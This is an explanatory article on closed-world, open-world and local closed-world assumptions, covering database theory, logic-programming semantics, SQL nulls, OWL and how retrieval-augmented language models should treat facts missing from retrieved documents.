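# Closed-world and open-world assumptions in language model reasoning over retrieved documents

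## What do the closed-world and open-world assumptions say about a missing fact?

The closed-world assumption treats a fact missing from a source as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Both assumptions developed in database theory and logic-based artificial intelligence, where designers had to decide what a program should conclude from a missing entry. The same decision now arises when language models answer questions from documents, because few documents list everything that is false.

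A reader wants to know whether any paper at MLConf 2024, a fictional conference, had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The reader has a list of titles, and none of them contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of every paper at the conference, the answer is "no". If the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", since a matching paper could be at rank 21. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of cases to introduce a benchmark for language models. The cases differ only in the list's coverage, which is the range of facts that it lists completely.

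A decent search engine would probably put a matching title near the top, so 20 results without one are some evidence that no match exists, and "no" is the better guess. But a match might not have ranked in the top 20, so a flat "no" would present that guess as an established fact.

### Three rules for a missing fact

The closed-world assumption treats a fact as false if it neither appears in the source nor follows from it, while the open-world assumption treats such a fact as unknown. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a record in which a piece of software, Service F, has passed its unit tests. A rule attached to the record allows a service to go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval. If the record also contained the approval, permission to deploy would follow, even though no line of the record grants it. The record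 doesn't mention approval, so permission does not follow. "Service F may deploy" is therefore false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption.

There are three possible answers. "True" means the fact appears in the source or follows from it. "False" means the source explicitly denies the fact, or the rule being used treats its absence as a denial. "Unknown" covers all other cases.

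The closed-world assumption saves writing because false facts can be left out. In a textbook example from artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a user describes an electrical system by listing only the switches that are up, and the program takes every other switch to be down. This works if the user has listed every switch that is up. In their survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) consider the assumption reasonable for a company's database of its own employees, or for university enrolment, since nobody becomes a student without formally signing up.

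The closed-world assumption can give wrong answers when the source is incomplete. The survey's running example is a small knowledge base (a store of facts in a fixed format) whose entry for Marie Curie lists only Polish citizenship. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a program using the closed-world assumption would answer "no", which is correct. It would also answer "no" for French citizenship, which is wrong, because Curie was a French citizen and the entry omits this. The open-world assumption avoids that mistake, but it can never produce a "no" from positive facts alone, and most knowledge bases hold only positive facts. A program that follows it would answer "unknown" about "calibrated retrieval" even with access to the complete conference index.

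So either rule gets one of the two conference cases wrong if it is applied to every missing fact. The local closed-world assumption avoids this by treating a missing fact as false only when someone has declared the source complete for that kind of fact. All other missing facts remain unknown.

| Closure rule in force | Complete conference index | Top 20 search results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-world assumption | "no" | "no", without justification |
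| Open-world assumption | "unknown", though the index settles the matter | "unknown" |
| Local closed-world assumption, with only the index declared complete for titles | "no" | "unknown" |

"Closure rule" here means whichever of the three applies to a given source and question. The rule can vary within a single table. In *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases*, Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues (2007) describe a computer science department's telephone list that is complete for the department's own members but not for outside collaborators. Bart Delvaux is a member, so any number not listed beside his name is not his. Leen Desmet belongs to the philosophy department, so she may have numbers other than the two listed for her. They call the area in which a database is complete its "window of expertise". The closed-world assumption is the case where the window covers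 everything, and the open-world assumption is the case where it is empty.

A program can follow the local rule by keeping two stores of information. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) showed this with a software agent that ran commands on a Unix computer. One store held facts about the world, such as which files were in which directory. The other held notes on where the first was complete. After running the command that lists every file in a directory, the agent recorded the files and noted that it now knew all of them. To answer a question, it looked for the fact in the first store and returned the truth value it found. If it found nothing, it checked the notes and treated the fact as false if a note covered it and unknown otherwise. The agent could therefore conclude that a file was not in the directory without storing a denial for every possible file name.

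### "Unknown" as an answer, and abstention

"Unknown" is the correct answer for the reader with the top 20 results, just as "no" is for the reader with the full index. Each answer reflects what that reader's evidence establishes, so a reader can be entirely confident in answering "unknown". Belardinelli and colleagues make the same point about their benchmark, where the label "unknown" follows from the closure rule and does not measure the model's uncertainty.

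Abstention is a separate behavior in which the model declines to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes refusals due to potential harm as well as those due to a lack of knowledge. A model may abstain because it found the evidence incomplete, because it failed to follow an adequate document, or because it tends to be cautious.

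A model that is unsure and a model that recognises that the answer is unknown can respond in the same words. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models ought not to answer directly, uses a second language model to judge responses, with instructions to count either case as abstaining. This is reasonable for catching models that answer anyway, but a good score doesn't show whether the model worked out that the evidence was incomplete.

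Experiments give a reason to care about the difference. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic questions whose correct answers were all "true" or "false", then repeated the test with "Unknown" as an extra option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models picked the new option on 34.5% of the questions. They chose an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" almost as often when it replaced "Unknown". Asked to explain these choices, the models attributed at least 94.6% of them to the question being unanswerable, although every question had an answer.

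It is less clear how often the models abandoned questions needlessly. Without the extra option, they got about 66% of the abandoned questions right, compared with 50% by chance. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer to roughly a third of these questions. The main tests also used small, cheap models, and Ling and colleagues found that increasing model size can reduce the effect. Still, an answer of "unknown" is weak proof that a model has assessed the evidence, even when the answer includes a statement that the evidence is insufficient.

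### Where a fact drops out of a retrieval system

For language models, the problem of missing facts arises mostly in retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method to combine what a model has learned in training with an external store of text, called the corpus, such as a company's files or a set of conference proceedings. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) names two main components, a retriever that selects material from the corpus and a generator, which is the language model that writes the answer.

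*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system works. Ahead of time, software splits each document into short passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and selects the passages with the closest embeddings. It may then re-rank them to put the most promising first. The language model receives the top few passages along with the question.

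Engineers choose how many of the top passages the model sees, and they set that number for performance. Even if the corpus is as complete as the official conference index, the model will usually see only something like the top 20 results, so a complete corpus does not guarantee that the passages in the prompt are complete.

Suppose that one paper at the conference did have "calibrated retrieval" in its title. There are three places where the system can lose it.

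**The corpus may lack the fact.** Perhaps the organisers accepted the paper late and nobody added it to the files. Razniewski and colleagues list reasons why knowledge bases have gaps, and most also apply to document collections: sources are incomplete, some documents are inaccessible, and compilers run out of time. Barnett and colleagues call this failure "missing content". The system should then reply with something like "Sorry, I don't know", but they warn that it may answer anyway if the question is related to the documents' subject.

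**The retriever may miss the fact.** *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings with the US securities regulator, separates two versions of this failure: the decisive passage never enters the pool of candidates, or it enters but ranks so low that the system may cut it off. The causes can be trivial. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) collects the mistakes of a system built to resemble those in commercial use. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage with the answer because that passage said "the country" instead of naming it. When asked which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence, the system retrieved the passages about both, but its re-ranking step dropped the one about H. Price. The model responded that the context did not mention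 Price's sentence, but still named the other defendant as having the longer one, although he had received four years and Price eight.

**The model may overlook it.** The title is in the prompt, but the model fails to use it. Barnett and colleagues saw this mostly when the surrounding text was noisy or contradictory. *TaSR-RAG* (2026), which proposes a more structured way of retrieving evidence, includes a manual check of errors made when the evidence was already in the retrieved pool. The most common error, at 33%, was failing to extract the answer from a highly ranked document, often because the document used an abbreviation or a different date format.

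These losses can look alike from the outside, since each may end in a reply that the documents do not mention the fact, but they bear on closure differently. If the model overlooks a title in its prompt, it has made a reading mistake, and the correct answer was "yes". If the corpus or the retriever lost the title, careful reading cannot recover it, and what the model should say depends on what it can tell about coverage. A "no" about the conference is reliable only if the corpus contains every title, the retriever delivers all of them, and the model reads them without skipping any. Giving the model the whole index instead of search results meets only the second condition.

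### Over-closure and under-closure

Min and colleagues use "over-closure" for answering "no" when the source's coverage does not justify it, as with the top 20 search results, and "under-closure" for answering "unknown" when complete coverage justifies "no", as with the full index. Both errors depend on whether the source justifies the answer. A model that answers "no" from 20 search results commits over-closure even if no paper at the conference had the phrase in its title, and the same reasoning will fail on some other question. A system can avoid over-closure by always answering "unknown", or under-closure by always answering "no", but one that always answers "unknown" is useless to someone with a complete index.

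Leung and colleagues found a clear case of over-closure in their system. When asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018, the model replied that the company "did not raise any funds" that month. The retrieved passages contained information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising, so the model should have answered that the documents did not settle the question.

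The same mistake can injure someone when the system searches medical records. Suppose a hospital has only part of a patient's history, and that part doesn't mention penicillin. A doctor checks the system for allergies, it returns "no penicillin allergy", and the doctor prescribes the drug. But the patient is allergic, and the allergy is recorded in another clinic's notes. If the system had returned "unknown", the doctor would have asked the patient.

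The harm from under-closure is harder to notice. Suppose a funding body has a complete list of the applicants it has excluded, and a system is asked about an applicant who is not on it. The system replies that it cannot determine whether the applicant is excluded. An official then investigates a question that the list had already answered, and the applicant may miss the funding round in the meantime. Golden and colleagues described the same waste in 1994, with a software agent looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. The agent asks the airline and finds no such fare. Unless the software knows that the airline's answer covers all of the airline's flights, it also has to ask travel agents, and it may contact the same one several times because that travel agent is listed in more than one telephone directory.

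## How do databases and logic programs turn a missing fact into a negation?

The closed-world assumption is easy to apply to a list of titles, because a title is either on the list or not. It takes more care with a source that also contains rules, such as the record about Service F. Between 1977 and 1991, researchers developed several exact definitions of which facts a program may treat as false. These definitions give the same answers for plain tables, but they can differ when the data contain an "or", when a rule contains "not", or when a rule depends on its own conclusion.

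### Reiter's closed-world assumption

The first formal definition came from Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a paper for a workshop in Toulouse that appeared in print the following year. It relies on the idea of a ground atom, which is a simple statement about named things, such as "Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". For every ground atom A that the database does not entail, meaning that A does not follow from it by ordinary logic, the closed-world assumption adds "not A". If DB is the database and ⊬ means "does not prove", the enlarged database is

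DB ∪ {not A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A}

The system then answers questions by ordinary deduction from this larger set. Take a timetable with three cities, two flights and one rule, in which x, y and z stand for any city:

```
direct(Vancouver, Toronto)
direct(Toronto, Toulouse)
one_stop(x, z) if direct(x, y) and direct(y, z)
```

Three cities make nine ordered pairs, including same-city pairs such as Toronto to Toronto. Each pair has one ground atom for a direct flight and one for a one-stop connection, so there are 18 atoms. The timetable lists two of them, and a third follows from the rule. The closed-world assumption adds the negations of the other 15.

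| Statement | In the timetable? | Follows from it? | Open-world answer | Closed-world answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct flight, Vancouver to Toronto | Yes | Yes | "true" | "true" |
| One-stop connection, Vancouver to Toulouse | No | Yes | "true" | "true" |
| Direct flight, Vancouver to Toulouse | No | No | "unknown" | "false" |

The definition refers to proof because the rule establishes the one-stop connection even though the timetable doesn't list it. A program that denied everything missing from the timetable would wrongly deny that connection.

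Reiter argues for the closed-world assumption on the grounds that false facts usually far outnumber true ones. In his example, a table of four teachers and three students lists four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Recording that the remaining pairs are false would take eight negative facts, and without them an open-world system cannot name anyone who does not teach student B. Under the closed-world assumption, the system returns the two teachers whom the table does not pair with B, and it doesn't have to store the eight negations. Reiter proved that, for simple questions like this one, it can find everyone who does teach B and subtract them from the list of teachers, provided that the database would remain consistent with the negations added.

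In *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web*, Doing and Wisnesky (2024) take these results to mean that the dispute between the two assumptions was "already settled in 1977", because users can choose either assumption and convert their questions accordingly. They are right about the mechanics, since the same stored facts can serve either assumption. But the mathematics doesn't determine which assumption suits a particular database, and Reiter warned that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain".

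The teacher example depends on two further assumptions, which Reiter sets out in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981). The first is that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. If the school employs a fifth teacher whom the table omits, the answer about student B may leave someone out. The second is that different names refer to different individuals. If a timetable lists a flight from "YVR", a program asked about flights from "Vancouver" will treat the two names as different places and answer that there is no such flight.

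### An "or" in the database

Suppose the airline adds a notice to the timetable saying that a new direct flight to Toulouse will leave from either Montreal or Ottawa. The database now implies that one of the two flights exists, but not which one. Since neither flight can be proved, the closed-world assumption adds both "no direct flight from Montreal to Toulouse" and "no direct flight from Ottawa to Toulouse", which together contradict the notice. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the system could now prove any answer to any question.

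Reiter gives a minimal example of the problem, a database that contains only "Pa or Pb". An open-world system has no difficulty here because it can return "a or b" as an indefinite answer.

He also proved that adding the closed-world assumption's negations to a consistent Horn database never makes it inconsistent. Horn databases are a large class in which every rule has at most one positive conclusion, as in "A if B and C". Single facts and flat denials such as "not both B and C" also count as Horn. A program can start with the stated facts and apply the rules until nothing new follows, which produces a single smallest list of true facts. Every rule holds if the facts on that list are true and all others are false, so the added negations cannot contradict the database. The notice about Toulouse lacks this guarantee because it allows two smallest lists, one with the Montreal flight and one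 with the Ottawa flight.

The timetable was Horn until the notice arrived. Ordinary documents contain many statements like the notice, so Reiter's guarantee doesn't carry over to them. Jack Minker later proposed a more cautious rule for databases with an "or". His rule denies a fact only if it is absent from every smallest list. It leaves the Montreal and Ottawa flights undecided but still denies a direct flight from Toulouse to Vancouver. Gelfond, in a paper on logic programming with incomplete information, notes that this approach can express only a limited kind of incompleteness because it still assumes a form of closed world.

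### Negation as failure and program completion

Reiter's definition specifies which negations to add, but a working system also needs a procedure for finding them. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a procedure that infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The programming language Prolog handles negation this way.

*Negation*, a set of lecture notes, uses a library as an example. One rule makes a book available if it is in the catalogue and not on loan, and the only loan on record is a book with the identifier Ull89. A reader asks about Lloyd's *Foundations of Logic Programming*. Prolog proceeds as follows:

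1. It finds the rule for available books and looks up Lloyd's book in the catalogue, where its identifier is Llo87.
2. It reaches the condition "not on loan" and starts a separate attempt to prove that Llo87 is on loan.
3. The only loan on record is Ull89, so this attempt fails.
4. The failure satisfies the condition "not on loan", and Prolog answers that the book is available.

For Ull89, the attempt to prove the loan would succeed, the condition would fail, and Prolog would not report the book as available.

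The conclusion about Lloyd's book is invalid in classical logic, because the library's record that one book is on loan doesn't rule out other loans. Clark's solution was to treat the database as containing unstated premises, which he called the completed database. These premises come from combining all the rules for a given conclusion and changing "if" to "if and only if". For example, the rules "a if b" and "a if c" become "a if and only if b or c", so a must be false when b and c are both false. A conclusion with no rules is false.

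In the library, the completion contains "a book is on loan if and only if it is Ull89". Since Llo87 is a different book, it follows logically that Llo87 is not on loan. Clark proved that every negation produced by negation as failure follows from the completion in this way. The procedure is therefore as reliable as its extra premises, which are true only if the rules and facts cover every way a statement could be true. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the logician Robert Kowalski as saying that negative conclusions depend on assuming that "we have all the positive information that there is to be had".

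The procedure can give wrong answers to questions that contain a variable. Suppose the reader asks Prolog for any x that is not on loan. If Prolog tries to prove "x is on loan" before x has a value, it succeeds with Ull89. The condition "not on loan" therefore fails, and Prolog returns no book, even though Llo87 is on the shelf. According to the textbook at artint.info, the procedure must postpone a negated condition until its variables have values. If a variable never gets a value, the procedure cannot draw a conclusion. In the library example, Prolog would first take each book from the catalogue and then check whether it is on loan.

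### A rule that depends on itself

For the timetable, Reiter's and Clark's definitions agree. For the library they do not. Since Lloyd's book is in the catalogue, ordinary logic reads the rule about available books as "Lloyd's book is available or on loan". The database proves neither half, so Reiter's assumption denies both and produces a contradiction, whereas the completion makes the book available. The two definitions can also disagree about a program without "not", even one with a single rule:

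```
p if p
```

Two documents can create the effect of this rule by accident if each refers to the other for its answer. For example, one office might approve any supplier that a second office has approved, while the second approves any supplier that the first has approved. If neither office has other grounds for approving a supplier, is that supplier approved?

Suppose a program's only rule is "p if p". Reiter's closed-world assumption adds "not p", because the rule does not entail p. The program's completion is "p if and only if p", which holds whether p is true or false, so it does not determine whether p is true. Prolog gives no answer, because the only rule for proving p requires proving p first, and the search never ends.

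Someone looking at the rule can see that p can never be proved, and could program a computer to detect the circle and report "not p". According to artint.info, a sound procedure should not do this, because "not p" doesn't follow from the completion. That argument depends on the completion being a good reading of the rule, and Reiter's result seems more sensible here, because the only support for the supplier's approval is the approval itself. The later definitions, described in the section on loops below, also make p false.

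### New facts can withdraw a conclusion

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that anything that follows from a set of statements still follows after someone adds another statement. Reasoning from missing facts is non-monotonic, because a new fact can undo an earlier conclusion. For example, if the airline adds a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse to its timetable, the closed-world assumption no longer supports the conclusion that no such flight exists.

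The textbook at artint.info uses an example about booking a holiday to show how a conclusion can change several times. A program assumes that a resort is away from the beach unless something shows otherwise. It also assumes that guests at a beach resort can swim there unless something marks the resort as an exception.

| What the program learns | What it concludes |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about a beach | The resort is away from the beach |
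| The resort is on a beach | Guests can swim |
| The beach is in an enclosed bay near a big city | It no longer concludes that guests can swim |
| The resort is in British Columbia, whose city beaches are an exception | Guests can swim |

None of the facts given to the program were wrong. A "no" inferred from a missing fact may be correct given the current facts, but a new fact can overturn it, whereas a conclusion that follows from the stated facts by ordinary logic still holds when facts are added.

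### Loops through negation

Rules that contain "not" can also form a circle. Suppose a benefits office pays a housing supplement to any claimant who, as far as its rules show, does not get a rent rebate. It pays the rebate to any claimant who, as far as the rules show, does not get the supplement. With e for the supplement and f for the rebate, the program is

```
e if not f
f if not e
```

This is an even loop because it passes through two negations. Prolog never finishes the query "e?" because it has to try f, which requires trying e again. The completion reduces to "e if and only if not f". The claimant therefore gets exactly one of the payments, but the rules don't determine which.

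**Stable models.** In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, proposed guessing the full set of true atoms and then checking whether the rules reproduce the guess. A guess that passes is a stable model. The check has three steps:

1. Delete each rule that has a condition "not B" where B is in the guess, because the guess makes that condition false.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, because the guess makes them true.
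3. Apply what is left until nothing new follows. The guess is stable if the result is the same set.

Under the guess {e}, the rule "f if not e" disappears because e is in the guess, and the rule "e if not f" becomes the plain fact e. The result is {e}, which matches the guess, so {e} is a stable model. By the same steps, {f} is another. The empty guess fails because both rules become facts and yield {e, f}. The guess {e, f} also fails, because both rules disappear and nothing follows.

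A circle with three negations behaves quite differently. Suppose three firms want to bid for a contract, and each may bid if nothing shows that the next one may:

```
b if not c
c if not d
d if not b
```

There are eight possible guesses, and none of them passes.

| Guess | Facts left after steps 1 and 2 | Stable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | b, c, d | No |
| b | b, c | No |
| c | c, d | No |
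| d | b, d | No |
| b, c | c | No |
| c, d | d | No |
| b, d | b | No |
| b, c, d | None | No |

The program has no stable model, and neither does any other odd loop that stands alone. The shortest such loop is the single rule "p if not p".

**Credulous and skeptical answers.** When a program has several stable models, a credulous system answers "yes" if the atom is in at least one of them, and a skeptical system answers "yes" only if it is in all of them. In the claimant's case, the office pays the supplement under one reading of the regulations and the rebate instead under another. Asked whether the claimant gets the supplement, a credulous system therefore answers "yes" and a skeptical system answers "no".

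This skeptical "no" does not mean the supplement is false. A skeptical system also answers "no" to the rebate, although every stable model includes one of the two payments. Anyone who takes both answers as denials will conclude that the claimant gets nothing, which contradicts the regulations.

The odd loop has no stable model, so a credulous system answers "no" to "may firm B bid?", because b is not in any stable model. A skeptical system answers "yes", because no stable model lacks b. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) call this "yes" vacuous in *Not What You Meant*, which uses loops like these to test whether language models can follow a stated meaning of "not". The skeptical system would answer "yes" for any other atom too. If someone added the three bidding rules to the airline's timetable, the combined program would have no stable model, and a skeptical system would confirm a direct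 flight from Toulouse to Vancouver.

Gelfond and Lifschitz originally avoided these cases by defining the meaning of a program only if it had exactly one stable model. They saw no reasonable way to choose between {e} and {f}, because the rules are symmetrical. When there was exactly one stable model, the answer to a question was "yes" if the atom was in the model and "no" otherwise. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, describes how programmers later found a use for programs with several stable models. In answer set programming, which dates from 1999, the rules describe a puzzle or a planning problem and each stable model is one solution, so a program with no stable model describes a problem with no solution.

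Lierler also describes an interpretation of stable models as the beliefs of a rational agent. The agent believes every atom in the model and takes every other atom to be false. Each stable model is therefore a closed world, and uncertainty arises only when there are several.

*The Well-Founded Semantics for General Logic Programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991) defines a single model for every program, in which each statement is true, false or undefined. One way to compute this model is to narrow the gap between an overestimate and an underestimate of what is true.

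1. Treat every "not" condition as satisfied and collect everything that follows. This is the overestimate.
2. Start again, but accept "not B" only if B is outside the overestimate. This gives the underestimate.
3. Start again, accepting "not B" only if B is outside the underestimate, to get a new overestimate. Repeat the last two steps until neither set changes.

Atoms in the final underestimate are true, atoms outside the final overestimate are false, and any others are undefined. For the benefits rules, the overestimate is {e, f}. It contains both atoms, so step 2 accepts no "not" condition and the underestimate is empty. Further rounds give the same two sets, so e and f are undefined. The three bidding rules leave b, c and d undefined for the same reason.

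Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* illustrates all three truth values with a small game. A position is winning if a player can move from it to a position that is not winning. The legal moves are from a to b, from b to a and from c to d. Position d has no moves, so it cannot be winning and lies outside the overestimate, which contains a, b and c. Step 2 therefore accepts "d is not winning", which makes c winning. It accepts nothing that would settle a or b, so both are undefined. That value fits them because players who start from either position can move back and forth forever.

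In the game, the loop between a and b does not affect the answers about c and d. Similarly, if someone added the bidding rules to the timetable, the flights would keep their answers and only b, c and d would be undefined. This caution also prevents the well-founded semantics from reasoning by cases. Suppose a claimant who gets either the supplement or the rebate is also exempt from a fee. The exemption is in both stable models, so a skeptical system answers "yes", but under the well-founded semantics it is undefined because it depends on two undefined atoms.

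Under the well-founded semantics, undefined atoms come from rules that depend on each other's failure, and a program can produce them even if it contains every relevant fact. "Undefined" therefore differs from the "unknown" of the open-world assumption. An atom that no rule or fact supports is false, just as it is under Reiter's closed-world assumption.

Bao and colleagues note that Prolog, the stable-model semantics and the well-founded semantics give the same answers if a program contains no cycles. The next table compares the circular programs, with the stable-model answers in both forms.

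| Method | "p if p": is p true? | Even loop: is e true? | Odd loop: is b true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reiter's closed-world assumption | "false" | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Completion | Open | Open | Contradiction |
| Prolog | Never finishes | Never finishes | Never finishes |
| Stable models, credulous | "no" | "yes" | "no" |
| Stable models, skeptical | "no" | "no" | "yes", vacuously |
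| Well-founded semantics | "false" | "undefined" | "undefined" |

The contradictions in the row for Reiter's assumption arise in the same way as the Toulouse problem. If "not" has its ordinary logical meaning, "e if not f" is equivalent to "e or f", but under the closed-world assumption both e and f are false, which contradicts it. In the row for completion, the odd loop is contradictory because its three equivalences together imply that b is true if and only if b is false.

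### Explicit negation

So far "not p" has meant that no proof of p exists. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) argued that programs also need a way to state that p is false. Without one, they write, logic programming "does not allow us to deal directly with incomplete information". A program with only negation as failure can only answer yes or no, depending on whether p has a proof.

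An example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, shows why the difference can matter. A school bus may cross a railway track if no train is approaching. A programmer could write this in either of two ways, with "¬" for explicit negation:

```
cross if not train
cross if ¬train
```

Suppose the sensor beside the track has failed, so the program has no information about trains. The rule "cross if not train" sends the bus across because the program can't prove that a train is coming. Under "cross if ¬train", the bus waits until something establishes that the track is clear, such as a signal or a report from the driver.

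With explicit negation, a program answers "yes" if it can prove p, "no" if it can prove ¬p, and "unknown" if it can prove neither. It can also reach contradictions that negation as failure avoids. If the program receives one report that a train is on the line and another that it isn't, it has both "train" and "¬train" and must deal with the contradiction. Under negation as failure, it would have concluded "not train" only because it couldn't prove "train", so the report of a train would remove that conclusion.

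Explicit negation does not force a programmer to write out every false fact. Gelfond and Lifschitz showed that a single rule can apply the closed-world assumption to one predicate, meaning one kind of fact, such as which cities have direct flights between them:

```
¬direct(x, y) if not direct(x, y)
```

A closed-world rule for direct flights makes a flight explicitly false if the program cannot prove that it exists. Suppose the same program also records flight delays as they are reported, but has no such rule for them. It answers "no" when asked about a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, because it cannot prove that one exists. It answers "unknown" when asked whether the flight from Vancouver to Toronto is delayed, because no report has arrived and no rule makes an unreported delay false.

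The railway example could use the same device. If the control room supplied a complete list of approaching trains, the programmer could keep "cross if ¬train" and add "¬train if not train". The bus would then cross when the list was empty, as it would under "cross if not train". But the assumption that the list is complete would be in a separate rule, which the programmer could delete if the control room's feed became unreliable. A closure rule can also include further conditions, so that it applies to one railway line and not another. Programmers can therefore use closure rules to declare that a source is complete for only some of its facts.

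## How can a source be complete for some questions and not for others?

Few databases are complete about everything they mention. Motro (1986), in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, gives the example of a music database with a table of recordings and a table of composers. The first can plausibly list every recording on sale, so a recording missing from it can be taken as not on sale. The second can't list every composer who ever lived, because many were unknown outside their own small circles, so a missing composer may still have existed. Each table therefore needs its own rule for whether a missing entry counts as false.

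Completeness also depends on a table's purpose. Motro points out that the composer table might be complete if it were meant to list only the composers whose works the Los Angeles Philharmonic performed that season. Some categories are too vague for any list to be complete. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count. A list of hobbies pursued in registered associations could be complete, but it would leave out most hobbies.

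### Missing values and certain answers

A database can also contain a row but lack one of its values. It marks the gap with a null, which doesn't explain why the value is missing. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of nulls. These include values that don't apply, values that exist but are unknown, and values that someone deliberately left out. A null in a "date of death" column could mean that the person is alive or that nobody recorded the date.

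Suppose that a value exists but is unknown. The standard approach in database theory is to consider every way of filling the gap, each of which gives a completion of the database. An answer is certain if it holds in every completion, and possible if it holds in at least one. Libkin, in *How to Define Certain Answers*, gives the usual definition, which for a question Q and an incomplete database D is

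cert(Q, D) = ⋂ {Q(D′) : D′ is a completion of D}

Here Q(D′) is the set of answers to Q in the completion D′, and ⋂ keeps only the answers that appear in all of these sets.

For example, a table might list three conference papers, each in either the main track or the workshop track, but not both. Paper A is in the main track, paper B is in the workshop track, and paper C's track is null. There are two completions, one for each track that C could be in. The last column shows whether a search in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, would return the paper.

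| Statement | If C is in the main track | If C is in the workshop track | Correct answer | Does SQL return the paper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is in the main track | True | True | "true" | Yes |
| B is in the main track | False | False | "false" | No |
| C is in the main track | True | False | "unknown" | No |
| C is in the main track or the workshop track | True | True | "true" | No |

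A statement is "true" if it is certain, "false" if it is impossible, and "unknown" if it is possible but not certain. SQL also has an "unknown" value, but a search returns only the rows for which the condition is true. A search for main-track papers therefore leaves out both B, which is in the other track, and C, whose track is missing, without showing the user that the reasons differ. In the last row, SQL compares the null with each track separately, gets "unknown" both times, and leaves out C even though C must be in one of the two tracks.

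SQL can also return answers that are not certain. Aref and colleagues give three SQL queries that most people would expect to do the same thing: find the entries in one table that are missing from another. Suppose the first table lists a funding body's applicants by number and contains applicant 1 and a null, while the second lists excluded applicants and contains only a null. One query returns nobody, another returns both applicants, and the third returns applicant 1. The certain answer is nobody, because the missing number on the exclusion list could be 1. Two of the three queries therefore return an applicant who may be excluded, which is over-closure. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) notes that SQL's treatment of nulls is neither sound nor complete for certain answers, meaning that it can return answers that are not certain and omit answers that are.

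*Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) notes that some questions have no certain answers, and that computing certain answers is intractable for questions that use the full range of first-order logic.

Aref and colleagues would remove nulls from query languages. They would split the data into smaller tables, so that paper C would appear in a list of papers but have no row in the table of tracks. This avoids SQL's confusing treatment of nulls, but a user still needs to know whether the missing row means that C has no track or that nobody recorded one.

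The idea of a completion also applies to missing rows. Under the closed-world assumption, the only completion of a table with no nulls is the table itself. Under the open-world assumption, a completion can add any rows that the database's rules allow, so a missing fact is usually true in some completions and false in others. Under the local closed-world assumption, a completion can add rows only where nobody has declared the source complete.

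### Open-world data on the web

The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for describing kinds of things and the relations between them, uses the open-world assumption. Programs called OWL reasoners use these descriptions to draw conclusions from data on the web. The data are usually in a format called RDF, in which each statement links a subject to a value through a named relation, as in "Apollo 11, crew member, Neil Armstrong". Darari, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, explain that RDF data count as incomplete by default. This suits the web, where anyone can publish more facts about a subject that somebody else has described. An OWL reasoner accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every situation the statements allow, so its answers are certain answers.

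The open-world assumption makes it hard to check data for gaps. Suppose an OWL rule requires every conference paper to have at least one author, and a file describes a paper without naming any. An editor would want an error message, but the reasoner finds no error, because the paper may have an author whom the file doesn't mention. It even concludes that such an author exists. Similarly, if a rule allows only one corresponding author and the file names two, the reasoner concludes that both names refer to the same person, unless another statement rules this out. OWL does not make Reiter's assumption that different names refer to different individuals.

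Editors can check for such errors with a separate standard, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL). An editor specifies that each paper needs at least one author, and a program counts the authors in the file and reports an error if there are none. This closed-world check does not contradict the OWL reasoner, which draws conclusions about the paper itself. The program has the whole file, but the file may leave out facts about the paper. Similarly, someone who has read an entire report can be sure that it doesn't mention a fire without being sure that there was no fire.

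SQL's own checks are more lenient. As Aref and colleagues explain, a row passes a check unless the condition is false, so a product with a null price passes a rule that prices must be positive. A search for products with positive prices would leave the same row out.

### Declaring what is complete

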